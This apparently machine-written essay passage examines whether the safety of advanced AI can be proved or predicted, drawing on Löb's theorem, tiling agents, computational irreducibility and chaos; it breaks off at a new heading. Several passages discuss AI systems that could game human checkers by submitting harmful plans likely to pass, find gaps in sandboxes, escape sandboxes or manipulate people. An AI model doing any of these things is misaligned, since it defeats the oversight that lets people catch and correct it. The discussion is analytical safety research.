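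Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting whether such a system is safe may be impossible. They claim that no intelligent system can be certain how its own deliberation will end, because it has to weigh the reasons first. Suppose an algorithm could determine whether a particular system will do harm. They assume that the algorithm must be simpler than the system, so the system could run it on itself and know for certain, without deliberating, whether it would decide on something harmful. That would contradict their claim about deliberation, so they conclude that the algorithm can't exist.

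The claim about deliberation is plausible if it means that a thinker can't know exactly what she will decide, but false if it means that she can't be certain of anything about her decision. Before she studies a chess position, an honest player doesn't know which move she will choose, but she knows that it will be legal. Likewise, a system whose outputs all pass through a filter can know that nothing forbidden will get out, whatever it decides. The argument is stronger where only the system's own decisions prevent harm.

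They concede that their premise rests on intuition and that their argument doesn't rule out predictions that are very likely to be right. A man can be fairly confident, for example, that he won't have ice cream for dinner. But they argue that the probability would need a provable margin of error, which nobody knows how to provide for a generally intelligent system. They also cite a 1970 theorem, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, to suggest that controlling an AI would take something about as complex as the AI. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a thermostat can keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees without modelling the people who open the doors.

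### Instructions from ants

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) considers systems whose possible strategies we can't all hold in our minds. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. A superintelligent system acting in the world wouldn't be limited to moves on a board, and people can't write a rule against a strategy they can't conceive of.

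It is hard to give examples of strategies that humans can't conceive of, since any strategy a human describes is one a human can conceive of. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, avoids this problem by imagining that ants have gained the power to make humans serve them. He assumes the humans really do what the ants have set them to do, and asks whether any arrangement based on the ants' concepts would turn out well. In several versions of the scenario, a fungus attacks the colonies.

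| What the ants arrange | What happens |
|---|---|
| Humans do familiar jobs, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | The humans never study disease, and the colonies collapse |
| Humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters | They breed anteaters on huge farms, release them beside the colonies and kill them, sometimes too late |
| Humans may do science, but help the ants only in the old ways | They identify the fungus and carry on as before |
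| Humans may only give information | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Humans may take only actions that ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal treatment |
| Humans may do anything that leaves the ant hills unchanged | They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, who stay on Earth |
| Humans do what the ants would want if they understood | A council guesses, and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

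The ants could not have anticipated the anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Conitzer contrasts this with familiar stories of AI going wrong, such as the one about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, in which people can see in hindsight what they should have expected.

Still, most of these arrangements fail because they prevent the humans from helping. When the ants limit the humans to familiar jobs, to giving information or to recognisable actions, the fungus kills the colonies. If the specification is only that humans must not kill ants, tight restrictions may well satisfy it, but they remove nearly everything that made the humans useful. The restrictions may not be fully reliable either, since Conitzer notes that humans limited to recognisable actions might lead ants towards an anteater in order to kill the anteater at the last moment.

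The ants could also have ruled out the farms without having the idea of a farm, by requiring that no more ants die than before the humans came. Like the rule that a self-driving car must not hit anyone, this rule specifies only the result. But it covers only harms that ants can name. The humans could obey it and still destroy something valuable that ants have no concept of.

How much of this applies to AI depends on how far ahead the system is. If it understands each subject only slightly better than a talented person could after a lifetime of study, people could still follow its plans with effort and help. Conitzer sees no good reason to expect AI to stop there, but he thinks AI that is superhuman in only some areas could also be very dangerous, and that present methods may be better suited to that kind of AI. A superintelligent system would still have limits. Yampolskiy quotes the observation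 that even an arbitrarily clever agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. But he also quotes the argument that the tenth century couldn't have contained the twentieth, even though people had the same brains in both.

### Checking an answer and finding one

People may only need to check the system's plans rather than come up with them, and checking an answer can be far easier than finding it.

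Suppose we want two whole numbers, both bigger than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. The obvious method is to divide by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes, from 2 to 79, all fail, and then 83 works. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A quick-witted person might instead notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). We can check her answer with the same multiplication, even if we don't understand her method or trust her.

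For large numbers, finding the factors takes far more computation than checking them. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing time on a single processor core. A laptop can check the result by multiplying the two factors in a fraction of a second. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. A much weaker mind can therefore rely on a much stronger one if every answer comes with a certificate, meaning evidence that the weaker mind can check for itself.

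However, many answers have no short proof that can be easily checked. One pair of factors is enough to show that 8,051 is not prime, but showing that a plan will never cause a catastrophe requires ruling out every way it could. A single argument can sometimes rule them all out, for example by proving that some property of a system never changes (an invariant), but nobody has such an argument for a plan's effects on an economy or an ecosystem over fifty years.

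A beginner can check some of a chess grandmaster's claims much more easily than others. If she tells him that a certain move is checkmate, he can confirm it by examining a handful of replies. To confirm that a quiet pawn move will win the game much later, he would have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. With thirty possible moves at each turn, the next two moves by each side can be played in 810,000 ways. She can explain her choice, but he can't verify the explanation without doing much of the same work.

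People have approved harmful plans even when no superintelligence was misleading them. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated a new refrigerant, one of the chlorofluorocarbons, by breathing it in and blowing out a candle with it. He correctly showed that the gas was neither very poisonous nor flammable, which were dangers people knew to check for. Forty-four years later, in 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that such gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

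A powerful search makes mistakes like this more likely to matter. Suppose human checkers wrongly approve one harmful plan in a thousand. That is a decent record if the plans reach them at random, but a system that considers a million harmful plans and predicts the checkers' reactions can submit one of the thousand or so that would pass. Even a system without malice might do this if it has learned to seek approval. The checkers could reject every plan that lacks a certificate, but then they would be like the ants who allow only recognisable actions.

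### Trusting a successor

An AI system that rewrites itself to become more intelligent can't predict exactly what its new version will do, just as its designers couldn't for the original. People may examine only the first version, so their assurance won't extend past the first rewrite unless that version's safety carries over to its successors.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an AI system could reason reliably about successors more intelligent than itself. By Vinge's principle, the system has to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. It therefore needs to prove a general statement, such as "for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe", because it can't prove that the successor will take a particular safe action.

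For a system that relies on proofs, the obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent set of axioms, strong enough for arithmetic, whose proofs a computer can check. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, even if T is reliable, it can prove this formula only for statements it can prove anyway. For example, a consistent T can't prove that 0 = 1, so it can't prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. In other words, T can't prove its own consistency.

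The theorem has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then P".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P". T also proves that it proves L, because it can check the proof. So T proves P.
2. Logicians can write out this reasoning inside T, so T proves □L → □P.
3. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Together with the previous line, this gives a proof in T of □L → P.
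4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By the first line, T proves P.

A hypothetical AI system called Alpha acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. Alpha is considering whether to replace itself with Beta, a faster system that follows the same rule and also uses T.

1. Alpha must prove in T that any action Beta takes will be safe.
2. It can't predict Beta's actions, so it argues from Beta's design. If Beta takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe.
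3. To conclude that b really is safe, Alpha needs to prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". It needs this for every b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given b only if T already proves that b is safe.
5. Some possible actions are unsafe, and a reliable T doesn't prove that they are safe. So Alpha can't prove what it needs, and it can't approve Beta.

Alpha could check each of Beta's proofs as Beta produced it, but it can't endorse all of them in advance. This is strange, because Beta's proofs are exactly as reliable as Alpha's own proofs, which Alpha acts on all the time. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

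### Ways round Löb's theorem

Alpha could approve a successor with weaker axioms. If T₁ is T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, a system that uses T₁ can approve one that uses T. But the successor then has to choose a still weaker successor. A system that starts with a hundred assumptions added in this way will have none left after a hundred rewrites.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for "tiling agents", which approve successors like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. One of their methods leaves the number of remaining layers unspecified, so every proof has to work for any number and each generation can follow the same written rules. They showed that agents can use such methods to avoid the Löbian obstacle. But their agents operated in simple, deterministic worlds, and the extension to uncertain worlds was crude. They left open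 how a self-modifying agent should decide when it has only probabilities.

Another approach uses probability instead of proof from the start. Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and others studied systems that assign probabilities to statements, including statements about those probabilities. One example is the sentence "the system assigns this sentence a probability below one half". If the system assigned it less than one half, the sentence would be true, and a system with exact information about its own probabilities would have to assign it 1. If the system assigned it more than one half, the sentence would be false and should get 0. The system can avoid both contradictions by assigning it exactly one half while remaining uncertain whether that figure is very slightly higher or lower. Christiano and colleagues proved that such a consistent assignment exists for all statements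 at once, so a system can have almost perfect information about its own probabilities. But their proof doesn't show how to compute the probabilities, and it doesn't cover decisions about successors.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is an algorithm that treats the probability of a mathematical statement as a price in a market. It adjusts the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept giving a probability of 90 per cent to claims that some very distant digit of π is a 7, a trader could keep betting against them and win about nine times out of ten. So the price has to settle near 10 per cent, at least until somebody works out the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm like this comes to trust its own later beliefs. If it learns that it will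 later give a statement a high probability, it gives the statement a high probability now.

That is close to what Alpha needed, but the guarantee holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantee also concerns beliefs, while Alpha has to decide whether to build something. Much work seems to have remained in 2018, judging by the titles of two follow-up posts from that year listed on the LessWrong page, "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" and "Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)".

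### Work on self-modifying systems since 2024

Abram Demski gave a general definition of tiling in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024). A set of properties tiles if, when both an agent and its successor have them, any self-modification will leave them intact. Tiling is therefore only half of an invariant proof, since it doesn't show that the properties hold at the start. An agent with terrible goals could also preserve those goals when it modifies itself.

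In 2025 Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a tiling theorem for agents that follow a version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best policy according to its original beliefs, without updating them on what it observes. As *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* summarises the result, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it has coherent beliefs and is logically omniscient. A logically omniscient agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it would already know what a fully described successor would do in a given situation, and Vinge's principle would hardly apply to it.

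The same note tries to remove that assumption. It argues that, under several other conditions, an agent that keeps learning may sometimes prefer to modify itself by mistake, but the average size of this error falls towards zero. The average would still fall to zero if the agent made a serious mistake at rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on. It would have made only seven such mistakes after a million rounds, but one of them could be a rewrite that removes its safeguards.

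Demski has since moved towards a question closer to the one AI companies face. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he now uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, and asks when the first should trust the second.

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested avoiding the Löbian obstacle by keeping a fixed top level that the AI doesn't rewrite. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system with a similar core. Its programs can change the rules of the language they run in, but before each change takes effect, a small trusted checker examines a proof that the change is a conservative extension. This means roughly that programs that already worked will still give the same results.

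In Amin's example, one change would let a number act as an instruction to multiply, so the expression (2 3 4), which previously meant nothing, would give 24. The checker accepts this change because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects another change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6. Programs can also change the standard that new changes have to meet, but only if they pass a checkpoint one level up.

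This design doesn't require the system to accept all its successor's proofs in advance. The checker checks each proof as it arrives, and people outside the system decide whether to trust the checker. Löb's theorem becomes a problem again only if the system tries to replace the checker itself. The guarantee covers the results of programs in a small experimental language, where "the same results as before" is an exact standard. Somebody would have to find a comparable standard of safety for an AI system acting in the world. Amin also lists which systems and checkers are incompatible as an open question.

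Much of the practical work on self-improving AI does not use proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues approximate this design with coding agents that edit their own code and take programming tests. They found that an agent's test score is a poor guide to how well it can keep improving itself, so they judge an agent by the scores of its descendants. A safety test might have the same weakness, because a version that passes could still produce descendants that fail. To judge a version by its descendants' safety, people would have to build and run those descendants first.

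## Complexity and chaos as obstacles to prediction

Wang and colleagues could find out how good a self-improving coding agent was only by building its descendants and running them. Some critics think every advanced AI system will be like this, for two reasons that people often confuse. One is complexity. A system may have so many interacting parts that nobody with ordinary computers could work out what the whole will do, even with perfect information about it. The other is chaos, in which tiny errors in our knowledge of a system grow until a forecast is worthless, even with unlimited computing power.

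### Deriving the whole from its parts

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, put the argument from complexity to Yudkowsky on a mailing list called SL4. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore (2006) uses the example of the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce some surprising patterns, such as the "glider", an arrangement of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and the "gun", a larger pattern that fires gliders forever. Loosemore is sure that no formula could take the rules and return a list of all such patterns.

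His argument about AI goes as follows:

1. A working mind will consist of many fairly simple parts that interact and adapt.
2. In systems like that, nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules for the parts.
3. To guarantee that the mind is friendly, its designers would have to derive its behaviour from those rules.
4. So they can't guarantee it.

Loosemore mainly attacks the idea that a mind will reason well if engineers build it from parts that follow the laws of probability. In his view, a complex system rarely behaves like its parts, and it follows that no one can guarantee its friendliness. He rules out only absolute guarantees, and says that other indications of friendliness are "a different matter". He also admits that a working mind might not be complex in his sense.

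Some facts about the whole do follow from the rules. In the Game of Life, a dead cell with no live neighbours stays dead, so a pattern can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction. If all the live cells start inside a square 10 cells wide, then after 50 steps they are all inside a square 110 cells wide, whatever gliders or guns have formed. Loosemore is right that nobody can derive everything about the whole, but some guarantees are still possible. He would also have to show that friendliness is one of the things nobody can derive, and he doesn't. Still, predicting friendliness does seem more like predicting whether a gun will ever form than like calculating how far a pattern can spread.

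### De Garis and the first run

In 2008 Hugo de Garis was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 neural-network modules, which were produced by artificial evolution rather than designed in detail. In *The Artilect War*, he predicts machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than people, which he calls artilects. The human brain has about 10¹⁵ connections, and he thinks engineers could never design anything so complicated by hand, so they will have to evolve it by generating many variants, keeping those that do best and repeating the process. He expects the result to behave in ways too complex for anyone to predict.

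According to 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), he added in an essay that year that people can find out how such a machine works only by running it, and that if it then proves unfriendly, "it is too late".

AI companies train networks by gradual adjustment rather than by breeding variants, but this hardly affects the argument, since nobody chooses the individual weights either way. The claim that people will find out too late is more doubtful. It assumes that the machine can do lasting damage on its first run, but developers can run a system in isolation. Isolation is a weaker defence than it seemed in 2012, because OpenAI's agents have since got out of their sandboxes.

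De Garis is too optimistic in one respect. Running the machine shows only how it behaved in the situations it met, and it may behave differently later.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, gives a reason why only running a system would show what it does. His best-known example, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells containing a single black one, and a simple rule produces each new row from the one above. The colour of a new cell depends on two conditions in the row above. The first is that the cell to its upper left is black, and the second is that at least one of the cells directly above it and to its upper right is black. The new cell is black if exactly one of these conditions holds. The column running down from the first black cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and it doesn't appear to settle into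 any pattern. The obvious way to find the colour of its millionth cell is to work out all the rows before it, and Wolfram believes that no method is much shorter.

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its outcome that is much shorter than running it. Wolfram explains in *A New Kind of Science* that this can be true even for someone who has all the information. For example, we know the rule and first row of the cellular automaton Rule 30 exactly, but no one has found a much shorter way to work out its later rows than running it.

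Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History*, applies the idea to AI. His argument has these premises:

1. Almost all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can do equally sophisticated computations. He calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence.
2. People and their computers therefore can't outrun such systems, and have to go through the same steps as the system does.
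3. An AI that uses the full power of computation will be such a system, and so may its surroundings.
4. So nobody can guarantee that it will "never do anything bad".

The principle is a conjecture supported by many examples, not a theorem. Wolfram has found a class of systems that look complicated but do have shortcuts. He says on Wolfram Science, the website that carries his book, that he strongly suspects such systems are very rare.

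Even if the principle is true, the conclusion is too strong. Wolfram himself says that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", which are features that people can predict without running the system. One of his examples is that the leftmost cell will always be black, which is easy to prove for Rule 30. The cell just outside the left edge of the pattern is white, its left neighbour is white and its right neighbour is black, so the rule turns it black and it becomes the new left edge. The same thing happens in every row. Rule 30 may be irreducible, yet this feature of it can be proved, so irreducibility alone doesn't rule out a guarantee of safety. Whether a guarantee is possible depends on whether safety is also one of the predictable features.

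Wolfram also doubted in 2023 that the argument applied to the language models of the time. When a model produces a word, data passes through the network once, which is too shallow a computation to be irreducible. Irreducibility could arise when the model reads its own output and continues, but he thought ChatGPT made little use of this in practice. Models now reason at length before they answer, and agents work for days, so this exception covers much less than it did.

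### Settling for bounded alignment

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that any agent with general intelligence must be a complex adaptive system, and that it will operate in a world that is also a complex system. The agent's behaviour emerges from the interaction between the two, so its designers can't anticipate every situation it will meet. Its values emerge in the same way and may change as it learns. Minai concludes that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle.

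He proposes a weaker goal, bounded alignment, in which the agent's behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects. He argues that people should expect no more of an AI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. He also thinks that useful agents need the qualities that make them dangerous. In his view, even a robot waiter would need creativity, imagination and motives of its own, because otherwise it would keep making bad choices and asking for instructions. This seems exaggerated, since a robot waiter could still be useful if it asked the manager for instructions several times a night.

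Failing to anticipate situations doesn't by itself rule out a safety proof, since the seL4 proof covers programs that nobody had anticipated. Changing values are a bigger problem, because a proof about an agent's present values doesn't cover the values it will have after another year of learning.

Bounded alignment may be a sensible standard for a robot waiter. An agent that makes a million decisions a year and behaves acceptably in 99.99 per cent of them behaves unacceptably a hundred times a year. We tolerate such lapses in people and dogs partly because a single person or dog can do only limited damage. If Minai is right that nobody can do better, we have a reason to accept imperfect robot waiters, but also a reason not to build a superintelligent system.

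### Simple structures and trained networks

Engineers often deal with complexity by designing a system so that its important property is easy to prove. On a busy railway, nobody can forecast a day ahead how delays will spread from train to train. But engineers divide the track into sections, with signals that let a train enter a section only when it is empty. As long as the signals work and the drivers obey them, no two trains are ever in the same section. This holds however the delays spread, so engineers can prove it without predicting them.

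Critics answer that nobody builds a neural network the way the railway engineers built their system. The engineers defined a section before any trains ran, so "two trains in one section" has an exact meaning in their design. Wolfram points out that ChatGPT's makers didn't build it in the traditional way, understanding every step. A trained network has no component that corresponds to "causing a catastrophe", and researchers who analyzed tiny transformers found that even those had parts nobody could explain.

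A trained network has invariants, but the ones that are easy to prove are useless for showing that it is safe. For example, we can prove that a language model will always choose its next token from its vocabulary of 50,000, but not use that to predict what it will write. Developers can also prove some properties of a sandbox or filter around the network, but these proofs cover only harms that developers can describe in terms of what passes through it. The argument from complexity is therefore much stronger as a warning that the provable properties may not be the ones people care about than as a claim that nothing is provable.

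### The claim that nobody can model complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go much further than Loosemore or Wolfram. They argue that human-level AI is impossible:

1. The only way to build it is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
2. To write that software, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
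3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can ever build such a model of a complex system.
4. So nobody can ever build human-level AI.

They apply the same conclusion to machines as generally intelligent as crows, and they compare hoping to build human-level AI to hoping to build a perpetual motion machine. If they are right, no superintelligent system will ever be built, so nobody will need to prove that one is safe.

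Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". We may not currently know how to model the brain, but that doesn't make it logically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the kind of impossibility Turing proved for the halting problem, but instead of a proof they cite the failure of existing methods and the opinions of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg. Rapaport observes that prehistoric hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, which their descendants invented.

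He also denies that AI needs a complete model of the brain. A program may get the same results as a person by different steps, and people manage with very incomplete models of the world. Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never asked for perfection, and that nobody knows how to emulate even a parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness.

Their book also maintained that nobody could begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport suggests in a footnote that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately. This points to a weakness in the premise that engineers need a predictive model before they can build something, because the developers of language models had no theory that predicted what their models would say and found out only after training them.

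Landgrebe and Smith tell readers not to worry about superintelligent machines, because people can't build what they can't model. But if people can build such machines without being able to model them, the claim that nobody can model complex systems is a serious concern for safety.

Landgrebe and Smith disagree with Rapaport about how safe self-driving cars need to be. Landgrebe and Smith want the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which they say is unattainable where complex systems are involved. Rapaport asks only that the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. His standard is reasonable for cars, because people can count the accidents and improve the design. It doesn't help with a machine whose first serious accident might leave no one able to improve it.

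Landgrebe and Smith, quoted by Rapaport, also argue that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". This is a claim about chaos, and we can test it on a very simple system.

### A chaotic system in one line

A simple rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to each result. Starting from 0.3, the sequence continues 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225, 0.0879. The rule involves no randomness, and anyone who knows x exactly can calculate the next value exactly.

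To see why forecasts fail, write x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle between 0° and 90°. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ).

So each step doubles the angle. (If this takes it past 90°, we can subtract it from 180°, which leaves sin² unchanged.) Any error in the angle doubles too. The error in x grows by a different factor at each step, but on average it also doubles.

Suppose we measure the starting value with an error of 10⁻¹², one part in a trillion. The error doubles at each step, so it reaches about 10⁻⁹ after ten steps, 10⁻⁶ after twenty and 10⁻³ after thirty. After about 37 steps it is about 0.1, and the forecast is nearly worthless. An instrument a million times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 steps, because twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million.

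This is what Landgrebe and Smith have in mind, and they are right about the exact path. But other things about x are easy to predict. We can rewrite the rule as

4x(1 − x) = 1 − (2x − 1)².

If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so its square is between 0 and 1, and so is the new value. The value therefore stays between 0 and 1 forever, and the proof doesn't depend on where in that range it started.

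We can also predict how often x will fall in each part of its range. For almost every starting value, the angle spends equal time in equal parts of the range from 0° to 90°. x is below 0.1 when the angle is below 18.4°, which happens 18.4/90, or about 20 per cent, of the time. Similarly, weather forecasters can use past records to estimate roughly how many wet days Leeds will have next March, although nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day.

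The map also shows that chaos and irreducibility are different. After n steps the value is sin²(2ⁿθ), so someone who knew θ exactly could calculate the millionth value directly. With Rule 30, by contrast, we know the starting row exactly but, if Wolfram is right, still have to compute every row along the way to reach a later one.

### Where chaos does defeat safety

Now suppose that x is the pressure in a boiler, and that the boiler bursts if x ever exceeds 0.999. Almost every starting value leads to a burst, even though this limit is only slightly below 1, which we have just proved x never exceeds. The pressure is above 0.999 whenever the angle is above about 88.2°, which is the last 2 per cent of the range, so it goes over the limit about once in fifty steps.

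There are exceptions. If x starts at exactly 0.25, it moves to 0.75 and stays there forever. But if the start is off by a trillionth, x will drift away from 0.75 within a few dozen steps and eventually burst the boiler. A short test would not be reassuring either, because an inspector who watched thirty steps would have about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

A chaotic system tends to visit every part of the region open to it, so it is risky to claim that it will never reach a bad state unless something keeps it out. An engineer could add a safety device to this boiler. The next value exceeds 0.999 only if the present value, x, is within about 0.0158 of one half, so whenever x is between 0.484 and 0.516, the device lowers it by 0.032 before the next step. No new value can then exceed 0.99898. The device needs a reading accurate to four decimal places, rather than twelve, and doesn't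 have to forecast beyond the next step.

To build the device, the engineer had to know which states come just before a burst. A line of algebra identifies these states for this map, but nobody can identify the corresponding states inside a large neural network. The device also has to act before the next step, so it would be useless if the readings arrived too late.

### What a superintelligent system couldn't foresee

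Chaos limits what intelligent machines can predict, as well as what their designers can. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a set of notes from a research group that studies the future of AI, compares three games. Most people can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and computers are far better than people at chess. But in pinball, no intelligence could plan the next shot once the ball has bounced more than a few times, because each bounce magnifies any error. A superintelligent pinball player would need to react faster or keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

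Parts of the brain are chaotic too. AI Impacts reports that tiny differences in the activity of neurons typically grow large in less than a second. Where this happens, even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would soon stop matching the original. Some behaviour is still predictable, because it doesn't depend on the chaotic parts or depends only on their averages. For example, we can often predict what a friend will order for lunch without knowing anything about her neurons.

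If this is right, some well-known fears about AI become less convincing. In one story, a machine says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, which starts a chain of events that ends with the machine in control of the world. No intelligence could plan such a chain if any step in it is chaotic. AI Impacts also doubts that a machine could manipulate someone by simulating their brain and testing thousands of sentences on the copy. For the same reason, a threat to torture exact simulations of that person would be partly a bluff.

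However, a machine could influence people without simulating their brains. Advertisers already do this with methods that work on many customers. A machine could also watch how a conversation was going and adjust, as the boiler's safety device does. Chaos offers little protection against computer hacking either, because engineers design computers to respond to the same instructions in the same way. Chaos therefore does little to weaken fears of manipulation or hacking.

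Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman suggest that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent system. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence, which would also explain the data, and because many things that people do badly aren't chaotic.

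Chaos strengthens the case against relying on anyone's forecast of long-run effects. Suppose people ask a well-meaning superintelligent system to confirm that its plan for the economy will do no harm in fifty years. If the outcome depends on chaotic events, the system can't predict it either. It could honestly offer only a probability, or a plan that people can keep correcting.

### Sensitivity during training

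Whether training is chaotic matters to anyone who hopes to establish safety before training, from the code and data alone. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen point and made two copies. They changed one copy slightly, sometimes by altering a single weight, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. They removed every other source of randomness, so any difference at the end had to come from that change.

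Researchers compared the two finished networks by mixing their weights in various proportions. If a mixture performs much worse than the networks it came from, the two have settled on different solutions. Changing one weight early in training reliably led to different solutions, while the same change later did not. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar pattern, with an early chaotic phase followed by a stable one.

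Kwok and colleagues made training more stable by using wider, shallower networks and by starting with smaller adjustments, but they couldn't eliminate the early sensitivity. Networks that had already been trained for a long time were far more stable, although extra training sometimes made language models less stable. Early in training, the sensitivity has much the same practical effect as chaos, but it isn't chaos in the textbook sense because the distance between the copies didn't grow exponentially.

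The networks in these experiments performed about equally well. Embryos, too, usually reach much the same form despite small disturbances. So developers may be able to predict how well a network will perform without being able to predict which network they will get. This is encouraging if safety is as predictable as average performance, but two networks with the same score can still behave differently on a rare and dangerous input. An assessor would therefore have to examine each replacement network, even if the developers used the same code and data and changed almost nothing else.

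### Sensitivity in finished models

A finished model can also be sensitive to small differences, partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 back to 1,000 after each addition. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. The chips that run AI models may add numbers in different orders, so the same model can get slightly different results from the same prompt.

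Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside two language models, with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. The smallest changes usually vanished, leaving the output exactly the same. When the changes were somewhat larger, cascading rounding errors sometimes magnified them more than a million times. When they were larger still, the model responded to the change itself, and rounding had little effect.

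A tiny error may still be tiny after growing a millionfold, so it matters most when two possible next words are almost tied. The researchers adjusted the prompt "The capital of France is" until it produced such a near-tie, then tried a fine grid of further changes, none larger than about a hundred-millionth in either direction. The winning word differed between neighbouring points about 16 per cent of the time, in a salt-and-pepper pattern. The top word normally has a clear lead, so the experiment shows only what can happen near a tie.

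De Garis worried that cosmic rays would damage the circuits of a friendly machine and make it unfriendly. These results suggest that a very small error will often disappear, but a cosmic ray can cause a much larger one by flipping a more significant digit.

A single different word can change the rest of a language model's reasoning. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compares pairs of runs of a language model reasoning towards an answer. The model's internal states stay close together until the two runs choose different tokens, and then they separate quickly. In the map above, the logarithm of a small error grows at a steady average rate, called the Lyapunov exponent. The researchers couldn't get a robust overall exponent for the language model because tokens change in jumps, so they treat the result as qualitative evidence of chaos.

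Long agent runs probably diverge even more, because a different word may be a different command, which changes the files the agent reads next. We shouldn't expect to predict the thousandth command of such a run. But a sandbox that blocks every route to the internet does so however the runs diverge. If a sandbox has a gap that agents would find only through an unusual series of commands, small differences between runs give them many chances to find it.

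## How far biologists can predict an embryo

Farmers relied on hens' eggs to produce chicks and not ducklings long before anyone had heard of genes. In 1943 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger gave lectures in Dublin, later published as *What Is Life?*, on what inside an egg determines the animal it becomes. He imagined a mind, borrowed from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, that grasps every cause and can therefore work out every effect. Schrödinger supposed that this mind could tell from the structure of the chromosomes whether an egg would develop "into a black cock or into a speckled hen", or into a fly, a mouse or a woman.

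He asked only what kind of creature the egg would become, and only "under suitable conditions". In 1994 the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert asked a much more demanding question: could one predict how an embryo will develop from a total description of the fertilised egg, meaning its whole DNA sequence and the location of all its proteins and RNA? (RNA molecules include the working copies of genes that cells use to make proteins.) The philosopher Alex Rosenberg quotes the question in *Reductionism Redux* (1997), which defends Wolpert's programme. Wolpert called the task formidable, since it might mean computing what every cell does, but he hoped that a simplified description of each cell would be enough.

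### Wolpert's answers and his bet

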